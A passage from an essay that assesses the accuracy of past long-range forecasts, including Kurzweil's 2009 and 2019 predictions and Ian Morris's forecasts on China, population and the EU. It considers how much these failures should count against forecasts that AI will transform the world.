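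Muehlhauser and Karnofsky disagree most clearly about *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A later study judged about 45 per cent of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as having been 90 to 95 per cent sure, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that getting nearly half of such questions right is useful even if the confidence was foolish. Both points can be true, and they suggest taking the content of Adams's or Morris's forecasts seriously while ignoring the tone. But Karnofsky's word "fine" is too strong. We can't tell whether 45 per cent is a good score without knowing how hard the questions were, and a friendly scorer can count many loosely worded predictions as correct.

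The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the best data on politics, because he wrote his questions in advance with answers that anyone could check. Muehlhauser found that accuracy in Tetlock's work declined less over longer periods than he had assumed, though people often cite it to show that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. The study was much more careful than Arb's, and it gives some support to the view that politics is the harder half to predict.

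### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil made more predictions with specific dates than almost anyone. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 and of 2019 in detail. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he graded his 108 predictions for 2009 himself, rating 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to score Kurzweil's predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he concludes that Kurzweil cannot claim more than 50 per cent accuracy. One group of assessors judged 30 per cent of the predictions true and 57 per cent false. Armstrong still calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, because the predictions were not yes-or-no questions that guessing could get right half the time. He also says Kurzweil is a very poor judge of his own accuracy.

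The predictions for 2019 were much less accurate. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives Armstrong's results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, with the rest undecided. Even these figures may overstate Kurzweil's accuracy. They are shares of all the verdicts that 34 volunteers gave on 105 statements, and if the verdicts on each statement are averaged, only three statements round to "true". He was especially wrong about virtual reality, which he expected to become so convincing that callers could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

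His largest claim, that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, looks much better. When he published it, most AI researchers would have called it absurdly early, but the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 make it far more plausible. He could still be wrong, because only three years remain and AI agents are unreliable. Even so, it would have been a serious mistake to dismiss the claim in 2019 because his predictions about virtual reality had failed.

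Kurzweil based this promising date partly on the mistaken expectation that engineers would learn to write intelligent software by scanning and copying the brain. Morris's 2010 chapter drew on similar hopes that computers would soon simulate a human brain, and in 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said this could happen within ten years. His team's best-known result, in 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons, while a human brain has some 86 billion neurons. Researchers have since run much larger but cruder models, none of which thinks like a person. A writer for Scientific American visited scientists working on such technology and found that none took Kurzweil's vision seriously, because the brain was too mysterious. They were right that the brain was poorly understood, but AI developers made rapid progress without understanding it, by training models on enormous amounts of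 text.

### Morris's record so far

Most of Morris's dates are far in the future, but he also relied on nearer ones. Around 2010 many forecasters expected China's economy to become the world's largest by about 2030, a date repeated in Quadrant's review of his book. China's output was then growing by about 11 per cent a year, but the official growth rate has since fallen to about 5 per cent.

At market exchange rates, China's economy was about 40 per cent of the size of America's in 2010, about 75 per cent in 2021 and less than 65 per cent in 2025. To catch up by 2030, it would have to grow nearly 10 percentage points a year faster than America's in dollar terms, which is very unlikely. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy overtook America's in the 2010s and is now about a third larger. The price-adjusted measure is better for judging what a country can produce at home, and market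 exchange rates are better for judging what it can buy abroad.

Morris was less specific in Moody (2011), *Long-term view of history*, where he said he was confident that China would overtake the United States at some point this century. In a later interview, PKU Financial Review's *Ian Morris*, he said that the era of Western rule had not ended and that American dominance would probably not last beyond 2070. That date is later than 2050, which he once gave as the earliest date for Eastern dominance, but well before 2103.

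In Carnegie Council's *Why the West Rules--For Now* (2010), the transcript of a talk, Morris said that most demographers expected the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2050. The United Nations now expects a later and higher peak. Morris also expected other institutions to continue eroding states, and gave the European Union as a sign of what was possible. Britain voted to leave the Union six years later, which weakened his example, but the Union has since begun to borrow jointly on a large scale, so the trend has not simply reversed.

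### How much past failures count against a new mechanism

A defender of Morris's forecast can answer that AI, unlike the steam engine, could design better versions of itself. This difference helps the forecast only if it removes the cause of the earlier failures, since nearly every forecaster in this history could point to something without precedent. Soddy's mechanism, for example, was also new, and his physics was right.

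Useful power grew more slowly than Adams expected, and reactors cost more than Strauss hoped, partly because people had to solve each engineering problem themselves. Machines that did research could speed up that work, which might help forecasts of capability turn out better this time, though the machines would still need mines, factories and permits. Forecasts about AI itself also have a poor record. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts contradicted each other, and both they and laypeople most often put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. This record is a good reason to distrust dates that rest on intuition, but a weaker objection to a forecast that starts from what AI systems can already do.

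The political forecasts failed for a different reason. Governments used the telegraph, the aeroplane and the bomb for their own purposes and kept fighting when it made no economic sense. AI does not obviously change this, since governments are already competing over chips. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how far this record should lower expectations. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success next time at 1/(n + 2). If the telegraph, finance, aviation, atomic energy and the internet count as five failures to end war or make borders irrelevant, AI's chance of doing so is one in seven. That estimate is uncertain because people remember these cases precisely because they failed. The rule would also stop being useful if machines took decisions away from governments, since none of the five did that.

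The same failures are poor evidence that AI and abundant energy won't transform the world. If people in every generation predict a transformation whether or not one is coming, another such prediction shouldn't change anyone's estimate in either direction. In 1933, someone who distrusted every claim about the atom because Soddy's gardens and Wells's world government had not appeared would have wrongly agreed with Rutherford that atomic power was impractical.
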